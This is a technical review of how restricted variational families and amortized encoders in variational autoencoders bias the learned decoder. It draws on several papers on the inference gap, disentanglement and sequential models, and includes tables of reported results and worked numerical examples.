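This is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), an older neural network with a layer of observed bits, a layer of latent bits, and connections only between the two layers. RBMs can describe a far wider range of distributions than a single Gaussian can, and researchers have used them for tasks such as topic modeling and recommendation. Shekhovtsov and colleagues suggest that a bias toward an RBM may be harmless when data are scarce.

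### Nearly deterministic models

A model can have a very small inference gap without being close to the consistent set. Shekhovtsov and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Dai and Wipf, who constructed a sequence of Gaussian VAEs that fit the data increasingly well while the gap approaches zero. Along this sequence, the decoder and encoder both become deterministic, and z and x correspond one to one. The posterior is then almost a single point, so its shape hardly matters.

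*VAE Approximation Error* includes a discrete example with two latent and two observed variables, each −1 or 1. The observation tends toward x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁z₂, and a parameter β controls how reliably. The second equation is the XOR again, but x₁ now reveals z₁, so the two observations together determine both latent bits. The encoder is independent and follows the inverse rule with the same β. A direct calculation gives a gap of 0.18 nats at β = 1, 0.015 at β = 3 and 0.0005 at β = 5, even though the decoder remains nonlinear. For two of the four latent settings, the encoder's log-probability is off by 2β, but as β grows those settings become so improbable that they contribute little to the average.

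Shekhovtsov and colleagues argue that such solutions are unnatural for a VAE, and their second theorem excludes them by assumption. It applies to finite sets of observations and latent settings, and it requires that q(z|x) and p(z|x) never fall below some α > 0. If the average gap is at most ε, then log p(x, z) is close to a function of the form in Theorem 1, with an average squared error of order ε/α² for every z, though that function need not sum to one. The guarantee is also weak for models of ordinary size. Ten latent bits have 1,024 settings, so α is at most 1/1,024, and the gap would have to be around a millionth of a nat for the bound on the squared error to fall to one. The theorem therefore constrains models whose gap approaches zero, but it barely constrains a model with a gap of one or two nats.

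### Training that starts from the correct decoder

Two experiments in *VAE Approximation Error* start from the decoder that generated the data, so any later loss of fit comes from ELBO training. In the first, the data come from four Gaussian clusters in the plane. The decoder labels the clusters with two bits, and the encoder, which has two hidden layers of 64 units, must treat the bits as independent. Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained the encoder alone, then both networks together.

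| Stage | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained, true decoder held constant | −3.65 | −3.74 | 0.09 |
| Both trained | −3.68 | −3.70 | 0.02 |

Joint training lowered the log-likelihood by 0.03 nats and narrowed the gap between it and the evidence lower bound by 0.07 nats. The loss in likelihood was tiny, but the posterior changed visibly. At a border between two clusters, an encoder that treats the bits as independent can shift smoothly from 00 to 01 by making one bit uncertain, but it cannot shift smoothly from 00 to 11 without also giving probability to 01 and 10. After joint training, the regions for 00 and 11 had moved apart, as had those for 01 and 10, and one boundary per bit divided the plane. An RBM trained on the same data produced a similar map.

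For the second experiment, Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, an image generator that learns by competing with a classifier, on the CelebA collection of celebrity face photos. They added slight pixel noise to its output and treated the result as the true model, with 100 latent variables. They pre-trained an encoder on pairs of latent vectors and images from this model, then trained the encoder and decoder on the ELBO. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, to compare images from the trained decoder with images from the true one.

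| Training | ELBO | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | −364,514 | 0.13 |
| Both networks, pixel noise fixed | −5,899 | 77.10 |
| Both networks, pixel noise learned | 9,036 | 117.87 |

The ELBO rose enormously while the images became much less like those of the true model, but a rough calculation suggests that the Gaussian family was not the main cause of the decline. Each image has 12,288 color values, and the log-density of noise with standard deviation 0.05 averages 1.58 nats per value, or about 19,400 nats per image. An encoder that located each of the 100 latent coordinates to within about 0.01 would lose roughly 500 nats to divergence from the prior. Unless the generator greatly magnifies small latent errors, the true decoder with such an encoder would have an ELBO of around 18,000 or more, about twice the best value in the table. Independent Gaussians can be that narrow, so the family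 allowed a much better score with the original decoder. Training evidently did not produce such an encoder, and it changed the decoder to suit the encoder it had produced.

### Word counts and binary codes

The third experiment concerns semantic hashing, which assigns each document a short binary code so that a search engine can find similar documents quickly. Earlier VAEs for this task gave the encoder word frequencies (word counts divided by document length). Theorem 1, however, requires the encoder's log-odds to be linear in the word counts. Doubling every count leaves the frequencies unchanged, so an encoder given only frequencies can satisfy the theorem only if W = 0, in which case the code carries no information about the text. Although a document's topic should not depend on its length, a longer document provides more evidence about its topic, so the posterior ought to become more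 confident.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues compared three encoders on 20 Newsgroups, with 11,269 training and 7,505 test documents. The table gives the negative ELBO on the test documents, so lower is better.

| Code length | Decoder | Linear encoder, counts | Deep encoder, frequencies | Linear encoder, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | Linear | 423 | 429 | 435 |
| 8 bits | One hidden layer | 413 | 421 | 424 |
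| 64 bits | Linear | 392 | 411 | 414 |
| 64 bits | One hidden layer | 398 | 413 | 417 |

The linear encoder on counts did best in all twelve tested combinations of code length and decoder depth. A hidden layer in the decoder helped with short codes but not with long ones. With 64 bits and the encoder on counts, decoders with two hidden layers lowered the training score from 296 to 134 but raised the test score from 392 to 406, which is overfitting. In this setting, a simple model close to an RBM generalized better than a more flexible one. The test scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the lowest reached at any point in training. The scores are also values of the bound, so part of the improvement may come from a smaller gap between the bound and the log-likelihood.

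Kyrylov, Bedi and Zang (2023), in *[Re] VAE Approximation Error*, reproduced all three experiments in a journal devoted to replications. They wrote the synthetic experiment from scratch, combined the original code with other public code for the face experiment, and reimplemented semantic hashing after consulting the original. All the experiments showed the expected qualitative behavior. *[Re] VAE Approximation Error* reports a test score 5 nats better for the best hashing model because of a newer gradient estimator for discrete variables. That is about a quarter of the 19-nat difference between counts and frequencies in the 64-bit linear case.

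### The gap as the noise vanishes

Theorem 1 describes the models for which the gap is zero. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for the gap when the decoder is nearly deterministic. The decoder generates x by adding Gaussian noise of variance r to each coordinate of a mean f(z). They assume that x and z have the same number of coordinates, that f is smooth and invertible, and that the encoder outputs the best independent Gaussian for every x.

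The key quantity is the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its column J_k gives the direction and speed at which x moves when only z_k changes. As r goes to zero, the encoder's mean approaches the z that the decoder maps to x, its variance for coordinate k approaches r/|J_k|², and

ELBO ≈ log p(x) − c, where c = Σ_k log|J_k| − log|det J|.

The determinant is the volume of the slanted box that the columns span, and the product of the columns' lengths is the volume of a rectangular box with the same edge lengths. The penalty c is the logarithm of the ratio of these volumes, so it is zero only when the columns are at right angles.

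The determinant formula for factored Gaussians gives the same result. When the noise is small, the posterior is close to a Gaussian with precision matrix JᵀJ/r. The best independent Gaussian keeps only the diagonal entries, |J_k|²/r, which leaves a gap of ½ log[∏ₖ(|J_k|²/r) / det(JᵀJ/r)]. The noise variance r cancels, leaving c, so the gap does not disappear as the noise vanishes, contrary to an earlier conjecture by Nielsen and colleagues. To compare the two predictions, Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder without orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder, with noise variances from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The ELBO approached log p(x) − c rather than log p(x).

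This limits when Dai and Wipf's way of closing the gap works. Reizinger and colleagues point out that Dai and Wipf allowed the encoder's coordinates to be correlated. With independent coordinates, a nearly deterministic Gaussian VAE closes the gap only if the decoder's columns are orthogonal.

The April 2026 revision of Allen (2024), *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, argues that the published proof is invalid. One step applies the triangle inequality to squared lengths, where it fails. For example, if a = x + 1 and b = x for a positive number x, then a² − b² = 2x + 1, while (a − b)² = 1. Another step drops a term for the decoder's curvature without justification. Allen gives no counterexample to the formula itself. For a linear decoder, the determinant formula establishes the result without the disputed steps.

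Allen also gives a relation that holds without taking a limit. For a Gaussian VAE with a standard Gaussian prior, the encoder's best precision matrix is I + (1/r) E_q[JᵀJ − C], where C is a term for the decoder's curvature. If the encoder's covariance is diagonal, training therefore favors decoders for which this average is diagonal. The average can be diagonal even when the columns of J are not orthogonal at particular points, because positive and negative off-diagonal entries can cancel.

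### A sheared mechanism

Suppose that the true mechanism is x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, with very little noise and independent standard Gaussian latents. Changing z₁ affects only the first measurement, while changing z₂ affects both. The Jacobian is

J = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

The matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), with lengths 1 and √2, and its determinant is 1. The penalty is therefore log √2, or about 0.347 nats. The exact formula for two latents gives a gap of 0.284 nats at a noise variance of 0.1 and 0.339 nats at 0.01, so the gap rises toward this limit as the noise shrinks.

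Rotating the latents by about 32 degrees removes the penalty. The new latents are

y₁ = 0.85z₁ − 0.53z₂ and y₂ = 0.53z₁ + 0.85z₂.

As in the factor analysis example, a decoder that uses the rotated latents gives exactly the same p(x). Its columns, (0.33, −0.53) and (1.38, 0.85), are at right angles, so the product of their lengths equals the absolute value of the determinant, which is 1. The ELBO is therefore 0.347 nats per observation higher for the rotated decoder. A VAE trained to the optimum would learn two causes that each affect both measurements, although one of the real causes affects only the first.

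Allen would not count this as an error. In the linear Gaussian case, Allen regards the original axes as immaterial because p(x) contains no trace of them, and treats the independent components of p(x) as the factors to recover. Allen proves that a linear VAE with a diagonal encoder finds those components, up to order and sign, if the VAE fits the data and the components all have different variances. That may be enough for someone who wants a compact description of the data, but not for someone who needs the original factors, such as a doctor for whom z₁ and z₂ are two illnesses and y₁ is a mixture of them.

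### The case for the gap

Reizinger and colleagues welcome the gap. They start from the observation that VAEs often learn latent variables that correspond to recognizable factors, such as an object's position or color, which researchers call disentanglement. Maximum likelihood alone does not explain this, since many different sets of latent variables can give the same p(x). The ELBO also favors orthogonal columns, a preference that Gresele and colleagues had already proposed in 2021 as independent mechanism analysis. They reasoned that separate causes should affect the observation in separate ways, which they formalized as orthogonal columns. In their experiments, adding the penalty c to a likelihood objective helped recover the true factors.

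If the true mechanism has orthogonal columns, the penalty is zero for the true model. A VAE can then fit the data perfectly with no gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, while many wrong solutions that fit equally well have a lower ELBO. The ELBO therefore selects better latent variables than the likelihood would, because the likelihood is the same for all these solutions.

To test this, Reizinger and colleagues generated data with three-dimensional Möbius transformations, which bend space but preserve angles, so the columns of their Jacobians are always orthogonal. The true factors and the prior were uniform. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between each true factor and its matching latent variable, which is 1 for perfect recovery. As they reduced the decoder noise, the penalty fell and the correlation rose. They then applied a linear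 map that preserved volume but made the columns non-orthogonal, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. The correlation was lower when the columns were further from orthogonal.

The second test used Sprites, computer-generated pictures of simple shapes that vary in four factors. The best trained model had a correlation of 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.989 for color and 0.933 for size. During training, the correlation was higher when the penalty was lower. A correlation near 0.99 is strong evidence of recovery, but one in the 0.80s is not, because the rotated latents in the sheared example would reach 0.85 although both are wrong. No rotation of two independent Gaussians can have a correlation below 0.71.

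The Sprites scores come from a favorable case. Reizinger and colleagues chose these factors partly because earlier work suggested that the images would approximately satisfy the orthogonality condition. They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which symmetry makes ambiguous. The noise variance was 1, and the images have far more pixels than latent variables, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In their synthetic test, a mechanism that violated the condition gave worse results. They suggest that less successful studies of disentanglement probably used data that did not satisfy the condition.

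### Later evidence on orthogonality and disentanglement

Orthogonal columns are not enough to single out one description of the data. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns, since even with a distance and an angle, moving outward is always at right angles to moving around the center.

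Allen adds a second condition, that the length of each column may depend only on that column's latent variable. Distance and angle violate it, because a small change of angle moves the ball further when the distance is larger. Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the distribution into independent one-dimensional factors, each controlled by one latent variable, and proves that it is equivalent to the two conditions together when the latents are independent. A diagonal encoder encourages both conditions only on average and only where q puts its probability, and it encourages the second only approximately. Allen suggests this is why disentanglement in VAEs varies so much from run to run.

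Simon and colleagues prove two results. In the first, the true factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Orthogonal columns and some technical conditions then determine the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each. The usual VAE prior makes every latent variable Gaussian, so this result does not apply to the sheared example. The second result allows dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values is possible. It favors Cartesian coordinates on a rectangular field and would favor distance and angle on a field shaped like half a ring.

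Both papers test whether the restricted encoder is responsible for disentanglement. Allen trained VAEs with diagonal and full covariance matrices on dSprites, a set of simple shapes with five known factors. Allen also varied β, a weight on the divergence from the prior, which has the same effect as multiplying the decoder's noise variance. Disentanglement and the orthogonality of the columns both tended to increase with β when the matrices were diagonal, but showed no clear trend when they were full. On CelebA, the two kinds of encoder gave images of similar quality, but with the diagonal encoder, individual latent variables corresponded more clearly to recognizable features such as lighting. This is consistent with the sheared example, where a rotation changes the axes without worsening the fit.

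The effect of β is harder to reconcile with the results of Reizinger and colleagues, who found better recovery with less noise. Allen's explanation is that more noise widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure toward orthogonality applies across more of the latent space. The two experiments used different data and measures, and neither establishes how much noise is best in general.

Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal Gaussian encoder with a normalizing flow and kept the rest of the model and its training the same. A flow can represent dependence between latent variables, so it removes much of the pressure toward orthogonal columns. The table gives the average and spread, over ten random seeds, of two standard scores that equal 1 for perfect disentanglement. The DCI score measures how far each latent variable is specific to one factor, and the mutual information gap measures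 how far a single latent variable captures each factor.

| Data set | Score | Diagonal Gaussian encoder | Flow encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites | Mutual information gap | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| 3D Shapes | DCI | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3D Shapes | Mutual information gap | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The more flexible encoder did worse on every score, which is the most direct support so far for the claim that the gap can help. But the diagonal encoder's scores are low on dSprites and vary widely on 3D Shapes, so the restriction makes disentanglement more likely but not reliable. Both data sets contain every combination of their factors equally often, which suits a prior with independent latents. Simon and colleagues expect VAEs to fail when the factors depend on each other, as hair length and gender do in photographs.

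## Measurements of decoders adapting to their encoders

In the disentanglement experiments, the evidence for the encoder's influence came from the learned latent variables. A more direct test is to train one model with an independent Gaussian family and another with a richer family, then compare how far each model's posterior lies from the nearest independent Gaussian. If decoders adapt to their encoders, the posterior of the model trained with Gaussians should be closer. This distance is the approximation gap of the Gaussian family, and measuring it requires estimates of log p(x) and the ELBO of the best Gaussian.

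### Estimating the two quantities

Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) with annealed importance sampling, which draws z from the prior and moves it gradually toward the posterior. It does this through a sequence of distributions proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^β, where β rises from 0 to 1. Each time β increases by a small amount Δ, the method multiplies a running weight by p(x|z)^Δ and then takes a random step in z suited to the new distribution. The final weight equals p(x) on average, so its expected logarithm is a lower bound on log p(x). They ran 100 chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions. The chains start from the prior, so errors in the encoder cannot affect them. Their other lower bound uses samples from the encoder.

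A lower bound alone is not enough to tell how far below the true value it lies. Bidirectional Monte Carlo adds an upper bound by running the chains backward from an exact posterior sample. Such samples are available only for simulated data, because when z is drawn from the prior and x is then drawn from the decoder, z is an exact posterior sample for that x. On 1,000 simulated images, the upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They agreed to within 1 nat on 100 simulated images for a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs that reduces every color value to 0 or 1. These results give little evidence about how tight the bounds are on real images that look unlike the model's samples.

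The search for each image's best Gaussian starts from the prior and can also stop too early. If it does, the measured approximation gap is too large and the measured amortization gap is too small.

### Exchanging the families after training

Cremer and colleagues trained each kind of model twice, once with independent Gaussians and once with a flexible family that combines a normalizing flow with extra random variables. They then fitted both families to both trained models, one image at a time. The last two columns of the table give the divergence, in nats, from the best member of each family to the model's posterior.

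| Data set | Family used in training | Estimated log p(x) | Best Gaussian | Best flexible distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | 24.60 | 1.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | −97.47 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | 35.05 | 1.69 |
| Binary CIFAR | Gaussian | −816.90 | 14.75 | 3.29 |
| Binary CIFAR | Flexible | −820.56 | 41.06 | 1.60 |

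On MNIST, the gap between a Gaussian approximation and the posterior is 17 times as large when the model was trained with the flexible family. A few separate peaks in the posterior could not explain this gap of 24.6 nats, because a Gaussian that covers one of m equal, well-separated Gaussian peaks loses only log m nats. Dependence among the model's 50 latent variables could explain it, since about half a nat per variable would be enough.

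The two models fit the data almost equally well. Training with the flexible family improved the log-likelihood by 0.86 nats on MNIST and 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST, but on binary CIFAR the Gaussian-trained model fit better. As in the XOR example, models with nearly the same fit can have very different posteriors, and training with a restricted family leads to one whose posterior suits that family.

On binary CIFAR, the model trained with a Gaussian variational family had an amortization gap of 37.47 nats and an approximation gap of 14.75 nats. Cremer and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the decoder, which had already reduced the approximation gap by adapting to the encoder. The smaller approximation gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the Gaussian family was the lesser problem.

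### Annealing and decoder size

Most of the contrast in the table depends on a training schedule called entropy annealing. In the ELBO, E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)], the second term is larger when q is wider. The schedule multiplies that term by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, over the first 400 passes through the data in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments. Without annealing, the best Gaussian's gap on the flexibly trained models was only 2.73 nats on MNIST and 2.92 on Fashion-MNIST, instead of 24.60 and 35.05.

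A plausible explanation is that the objective does not reward a wide q early in the schedule, and the shape of a very narrow q hardly matters. The decoder can then develop a complicated posterior before the family begins to constrain it. On Fashion-MNIST, omitting annealing lowered the log-likelihood by about 5 nats with either family. In the runs without annealing, the best flexible distribution for the Gaussian-trained MNIST model scored 0.12 nats below the best Gaussian. The flexible family can reproduce any independent Gaussian, so this gap gives an idea of the measurement error.

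Larger decoders had posteriors closer to Gaussian. As the number of hidden layers increased from 0 to 2 to 4, the approximation gap on MNIST fell from 3.90 to 1.83 to 1.63 nats, and the log-likelihood rose from −100.52 to −84.78 to −82.19. Cremer and colleagues conclude that a decoder with more capacity can adapt better to the approximation. The larger gap without hidden layers fits the earlier finding that a linear decoder alone is not enough to put a model in the consistent set.

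### What the comparison cannot separate

Each row of the table describes a separately trained model, and the models differ in their decoders, fit and number of encoder parameters. The tables report no spread over repeated runs. Since nobody knows the process that generates photographs of clothing, the comparison also cannot show whether Gaussian training simplified the posterior or flexible training complicated it. The contrast did recur when Cremer and colleagues used larger encoders. The gap between the best Gaussian and the flexibly trained models' posteriors was then 19.72 nats on MNIST and 33.52 on Fashion-MNIST.

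The flexible family can also reduce the amortization gap, not just the approximation gap. To isolate its effect on inference, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, then fixed the decoder and trained new encoders with no hidden layers, so the posterior was the same for all of them. Replacing a Gaussian family with a flow reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortization gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. The flow's extra parameters made up for much of the encoder's weakness, so when a model improves with a flow, better amortization may be the reason.

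### A linear model that loses its correlation

Synthetic data avoid the uncertainty about the true process. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, constructed a linear model in which the decoder cannot reduce the gap without also damaging the fit. Two standard Gaussian latent variables produce two measurements, x = Lz + noise, where the noise has variance 0.004 and L must be lower triangular. The true matrix is approximately

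L = [[0.79, 0], [1.10, 1.43]].

The matrix's columns are far from orthogonal. The model cannot use the rotation that closed the gap in the factor analysis example, because the rotated matrix would not be triangular.

Yacoby and colleagues report a negative ELBO, excluding the constant entropy of the data, of 0.532 nats for the true model and 0.196 nats for the model with the best ELBO. The true model fits perfectly, so its 0.532 nats are entirely inference gap, and the determinant formula for factored Gaussians gives the same number. Minimizing the loss with the same formulas reproduces the 0.196 nats, of which 0.162 are lost fit and 0.034 are inference gap. The correlation between the two measurements is 0.61 in the data but only 0.12 in the trained model.

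The formulas predict an average test log-likelihood of −3.13 for that model, compared with −2.97 for the true distribution. In the experiments on the linear example, ordinary VAE training and three variants all scored −3.15, with a spread of 0.04. This agreement with the prediction makes it unlikely that poor optimization caused the lower likelihood.

### Two conditions for serious damage

The triangular restriction is artificial, and a neural network decoder can usually find another model that fits. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, therefore asked when a flexible decoder would still sacrifice fit. They propose two conditions that must hold together:

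- The true model's posterior is hard for independent Gaussians to approximate at a large share of the observations.
- No available decoder fits the data well and also has simpler posteriors.

They prove that the best ELBO solution misestimates p(x) when a formal version of these conditions holds. The proof is short because the formal version of the first condition already assumes that some decoder has a higher ELBO than the true one. They also conjecture that both conditions are necessary for serious damage, and support this with experiments.

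The experiments used low-dimensional data and decoders with three hidden layers, more than enough to represent the true function. For each data set, Yacoby and colleagues started five training runs from the true parameters and five from random ones, then kept the run with the highest ELBO on validation data. They fixed the noise variance and the number of latent variables at their true values.

In the Figure-8 data, a single latent variable z traces a curve that passes close to itself. An observation there could have come from two distant values of z, so its posterior has two peaks. This is true for every continuous way of tracing the curve. The trained decoder bent the curve away from itself. In the Clusters data, the latent variable moves around a circle in smoothed steps, and the flat stretches produce dense clusters. The trained decoder made the steps less steep and put probability between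 the clusters, where there should be almost none. Someone who used this model to detect unusual observations would accept points there as normal.

One test statistic compares generated samples with real ones, and lower values mean a better match. On Figure-8, it was 0.066 ± 0.014 for the VAE and 0.036 ± 0.013 for an importance-weighted model, which in effect uses a richer variational family. A VAE whose encoder trains longer between decoder updates averaged 0.040, but its spread of 0.081 is too large to show how much of the VAE's poorer match came from the Gaussian family and how much from an encoder that lagged behind the decoder.

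Two further data sets each satisfy only one condition. In the first, a circle, only a few observations have two-peaked posteriors, and the VAE learned the distribution well. In the second, the true decoder computes |z|, so z and −z explain an observation equally well and almost every posterior has two peaks. The VAE again learned p(x) well, but with a different decoder. One such decoder is f(z) = Φ⁻¹(½ + ½Φ(z)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It produces exactly the distribution of |z| but is strictly increasing, so each noise-free observation comes from only one z. If z and −z stood for two illnesses with the same symptoms, the new model would no longer show a doctor that either illness was possible.

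*The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes a similar case in which the posterior has peaks at √x and −√x for large x. In that case, training with a Gaussian encoder restricts the decoder to a mostly linear function of z.

### Noise, dimension and labels

The same bias affects settings that practitioners often choose with the ELBO, such as the noise variance. For given encoder and decoder parameters, the noise variance with the highest ELBO is the average squared difference between an observation and the decoder's prediction from a z sampled from the encoder. If the encoder samples values of z that have almost no posterior probability, the predictions are worse and the estimated noise is larger. Yacoby and colleagues used data arranged as dots along a spiral, with a true noise variance of 0.01. They obtained 0.014 when they estimated the variance after training and 0.020 when they learned it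 during training.

Training with the ELBO can also favor models with more latent variables than the data requires. Yacoby and colleagues mapped the Figure-8 and Clusters data, each generated from one latent variable, into five dimensions. They then trained models with one, two or three latent variables and let each model learn its noise. On Figure-8, the negative ELBO improved from −0.127 with one latent variable to −0.260 with two. On Clusters, it improved from 4.433 to 4.385, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. The extra variables absorb part of what had been noise, and the posteriors become simpler. Importance-weighted training showed no such preference on Clusters, where its scores for one, two and three variables were 4.287, 4.298 and 4.295.

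Labeling some of the observations does not necessarily prevent the distortion. In another data set, two groups lie on the same semicircle but are distributed differently along it, and the model receives the group label for only part of the data. An unlabeled observation could belong to either group, with a different z for each, so the posterior over z has two peaks. The VAE learned the overall distribution well but used nearly the same decoder for both groups, so it is useless for generating an example of how a member of one group would look in the other. Importance-weighted training kept the groups distinct but overfitted the few labels and modeled the overall distribution worse than the VAE did.

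### Distortion from the family and from amortization

All these experiments used an encoder, so the variational family is only one possible source of the distortion. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, separate the sources by comparing two penalties on the decoder:

family penalty = E_data[min over q in the family of KL(q ‖ p(z|x))],

amortized penalty = min over encoders of E_data[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))].

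When inference is optimized separately for each observation, the penalty depends only on the shape of each posterior. With an encoder, it also depends on how the posterior changes from one observation to the next. A model whose posteriors are all perfect independent Gaussians has no family penalty, but it still has an amortized penalty if similar images have very different posteriors and the encoder cannot match those differences. Training can then raise the ELBO by making the posterior vary more smoothly across images.

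Several studies from 2026 examine amortization on its own. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyzes networks that infer a function from n examples when the approximating family contains the exact posterior, so the whole gap is due to amortization. If the encoder averages its features over the examples, the error in the posterior's variance contributes a gap proportional to 1/n. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) reduced the amortization gap on synthetic data with known posteriors by letting a second network adjust the encoder for each input.

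A related problem arises in sparse autoencoders, which describe another neural network's activations as combinations of a few features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that their encoder may miss a better sparse description that a separate search would find. These results concern the encoder's error for a given decoder or target, and do not measure how much a decoder changes in response.

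### Restricting the encoder on purpose

Shu and colleagues measured how the decoder responds to a change in the encoder, keeping the decoder's architecture and the Gaussian family fixed. In their main method, the encoder receives an image with random noise added but must still approximate the posterior of the clean image. If the encoder is otherwise unrestricted and the posteriors lie in the family, its best output is a weighted average of the posterior parameters of nearby training images. Nearby images therefore get similar distributions, and training favors decoders for which these similar distributions are accurate.

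The table compares test results for an ordinary encoder, an encoder that receives noisy images in half of its objective, and, on MNIST, a larger encoder. OMNIGLOT contains handwritten characters and Caltech object silhouettes. The log-likelihood estimates use a separate optimization for each image, so a difference in log-likelihood reflects a change in the decoder.

| Data set | Encoder | Log-likelihood | Inference gap |
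|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | −86.93 | 8.54 |
| MNIST | Noisy input | −86.46 | 6.34 |
| MNIST | Larger | −87.43 | 11.32 |
| OMNIGLOT | Ordinary | −110.32 | 12.03 |
| OMNIGLOT | Noisy input | −109.31 | 12.56 |
| Caltech | Ordinary | −109.14 | 28.90 |
| Caltech | Noisy input | −108.64 | 23.40 |

The restriction improved the log-likelihood on all three data sets, by 0.5 to 1 nat. Limiting the size of the encoder's weights, which also makes the encoder smoother, had a similar effect on MNIST. The distortion was useful because the data sets are small and maximum likelihood would overfit them. Too much noise made the models underfit, so the benefit depends on choosing the amount with validation data. On OMNIGLOT, the model with the better fit had a slightly larger inference gap, so the gap cannot be used to measure the damage to the model.

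### Encoders that overfit

An encoder can also be accurate on the training images and inaccurate on new ones. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated this problem by saving a VAE at intervals during training. For each saved version, they kept the decoder unchanged and retrained the encoder on the test images. On MNIST, the test score got steadily worse during training with the original encoder but only slightly worse with the retrained one, so most of the apparent overfitting came from the encoder.

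Retraining on test data is a diagnostic, not a practical remedy. Zhang and colleagues also trained the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and samples from the decoder, which gives it an unlimited supply of new images. On black-and-white MNIST, the test score improved from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, or about 7 nats per image. On CIFAR-10, it improved from 4.592 to 4.572 bits per color value, or about 43 nats per image. The decoder, and therefore p(x), did not change in either case. Two systems with the same generative model can therefore have test ELBOs that differ by several nats.

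This overfitting differs from an ordinary amortization gap, which is already present on the training data and influences the decoder there. An encoder that fits the training images too closely puts less pressure on the decoder but also no longer regularizes it. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the larger encoder lowered the test ELBO on MNIST by about 3.3 nats, of which 2.8 came from a wider inference gap and 0.5 from a worse decoder. Cremer and colleagues had found that a larger encoder on Fashion-MNIST overfitted without a noticeable loss of likelihood, so the harm to the decoder does not always occur.

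### Encoders that cannot see the future

In models of sequences, the true posterior over a hidden state depends on later observations as well as earlier ones. Many encoders see only the earlier ones, partly because a robot or a forecaster has to estimate the current state before later observations arrive. *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting loss the conditioning gap. A richer variational family or a larger network can't remove it, because the encoder must still give the same q to every sequence with the same past.

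The best shared distribution is

q(z|past) ∝ exp(E[log p(z|past, future)]),

where the average is over possible futures. This is a geometric average of the full posteriors. The correct posterior given only the past is their ordinary average, which keeps every value of z that some future would support. A geometric average is close to zero wherever any likely future makes z very improbable. If two futures imply well-separated states, the shared q can end up concentrated between them, at a state that neither future supports.

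Bayer and colleagues illustrate the effect on learning with a single latent variable. The data have a standard Gaussian distribution, and the model is x = az + noise, with a standard Gaussian prior and noise variance 0.1. The data distribution corresponds to a = √0.9 ≈ 0.95. In this extreme case the encoder sees nothing at all, so one q must serve every x. The best choice has mean zero and variance 1/(1 + 10a²), the same variance as the full posterior. (The paper gives 1/(1 + 100a²), but averaging log-densities of equal width does not make the result narrower.) Substituting this q into the ELBO gives

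average ELBO = −4.77 − ½ log(1 + 10a²).

The evidence lower bound is highest at a = 0, where the decoder ignores z. Changing a from its true value to zero lowers the average log-likelihood from −1.42 to −4.77 but also removes an inference gap of 4.5 nats. The Gaussian family contains the true posterior for every a, so the missing input causes all of the distortion.

The experiments with real sequences are less extreme. In one, the model generates an MNIST digit row by row, and the first rows could belong to a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. The ELBO was −98.99 with an encoder given only the rows so far and −88.45 with one given the whole image. Better inference alone could explain this difference, so Bayer and colleagues also used a classifier to label 10,000 images generated by each model. The digits should occur about equally often, but the decoder trained with the restricted encoder had learned the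 wrong proportions. Its divergence from equal frequencies was 0.098, compared with 0.015 for the other decoder and 0.002 for the real data.

For drone flights, Bayer and colleagues compared an encoder that saw the whole flight with one that looked ahead at the first seven positions and then saw only the past. The test ELBO was 2.41 for the first and 2.13 for the second. To compare the models without their encoders, they estimated the drone's state with a particle filter, a sampling method that works directly from the generative model. The model trained with the whole flight then predicted final positions closer to the true ones in almost all cases. On traffic speeds near Seattle, however, the encoder with the initial look ahead did as well on the test data (−2.75) as the one with full information (−2.78). An encoder with no look ahead scored −2.97.

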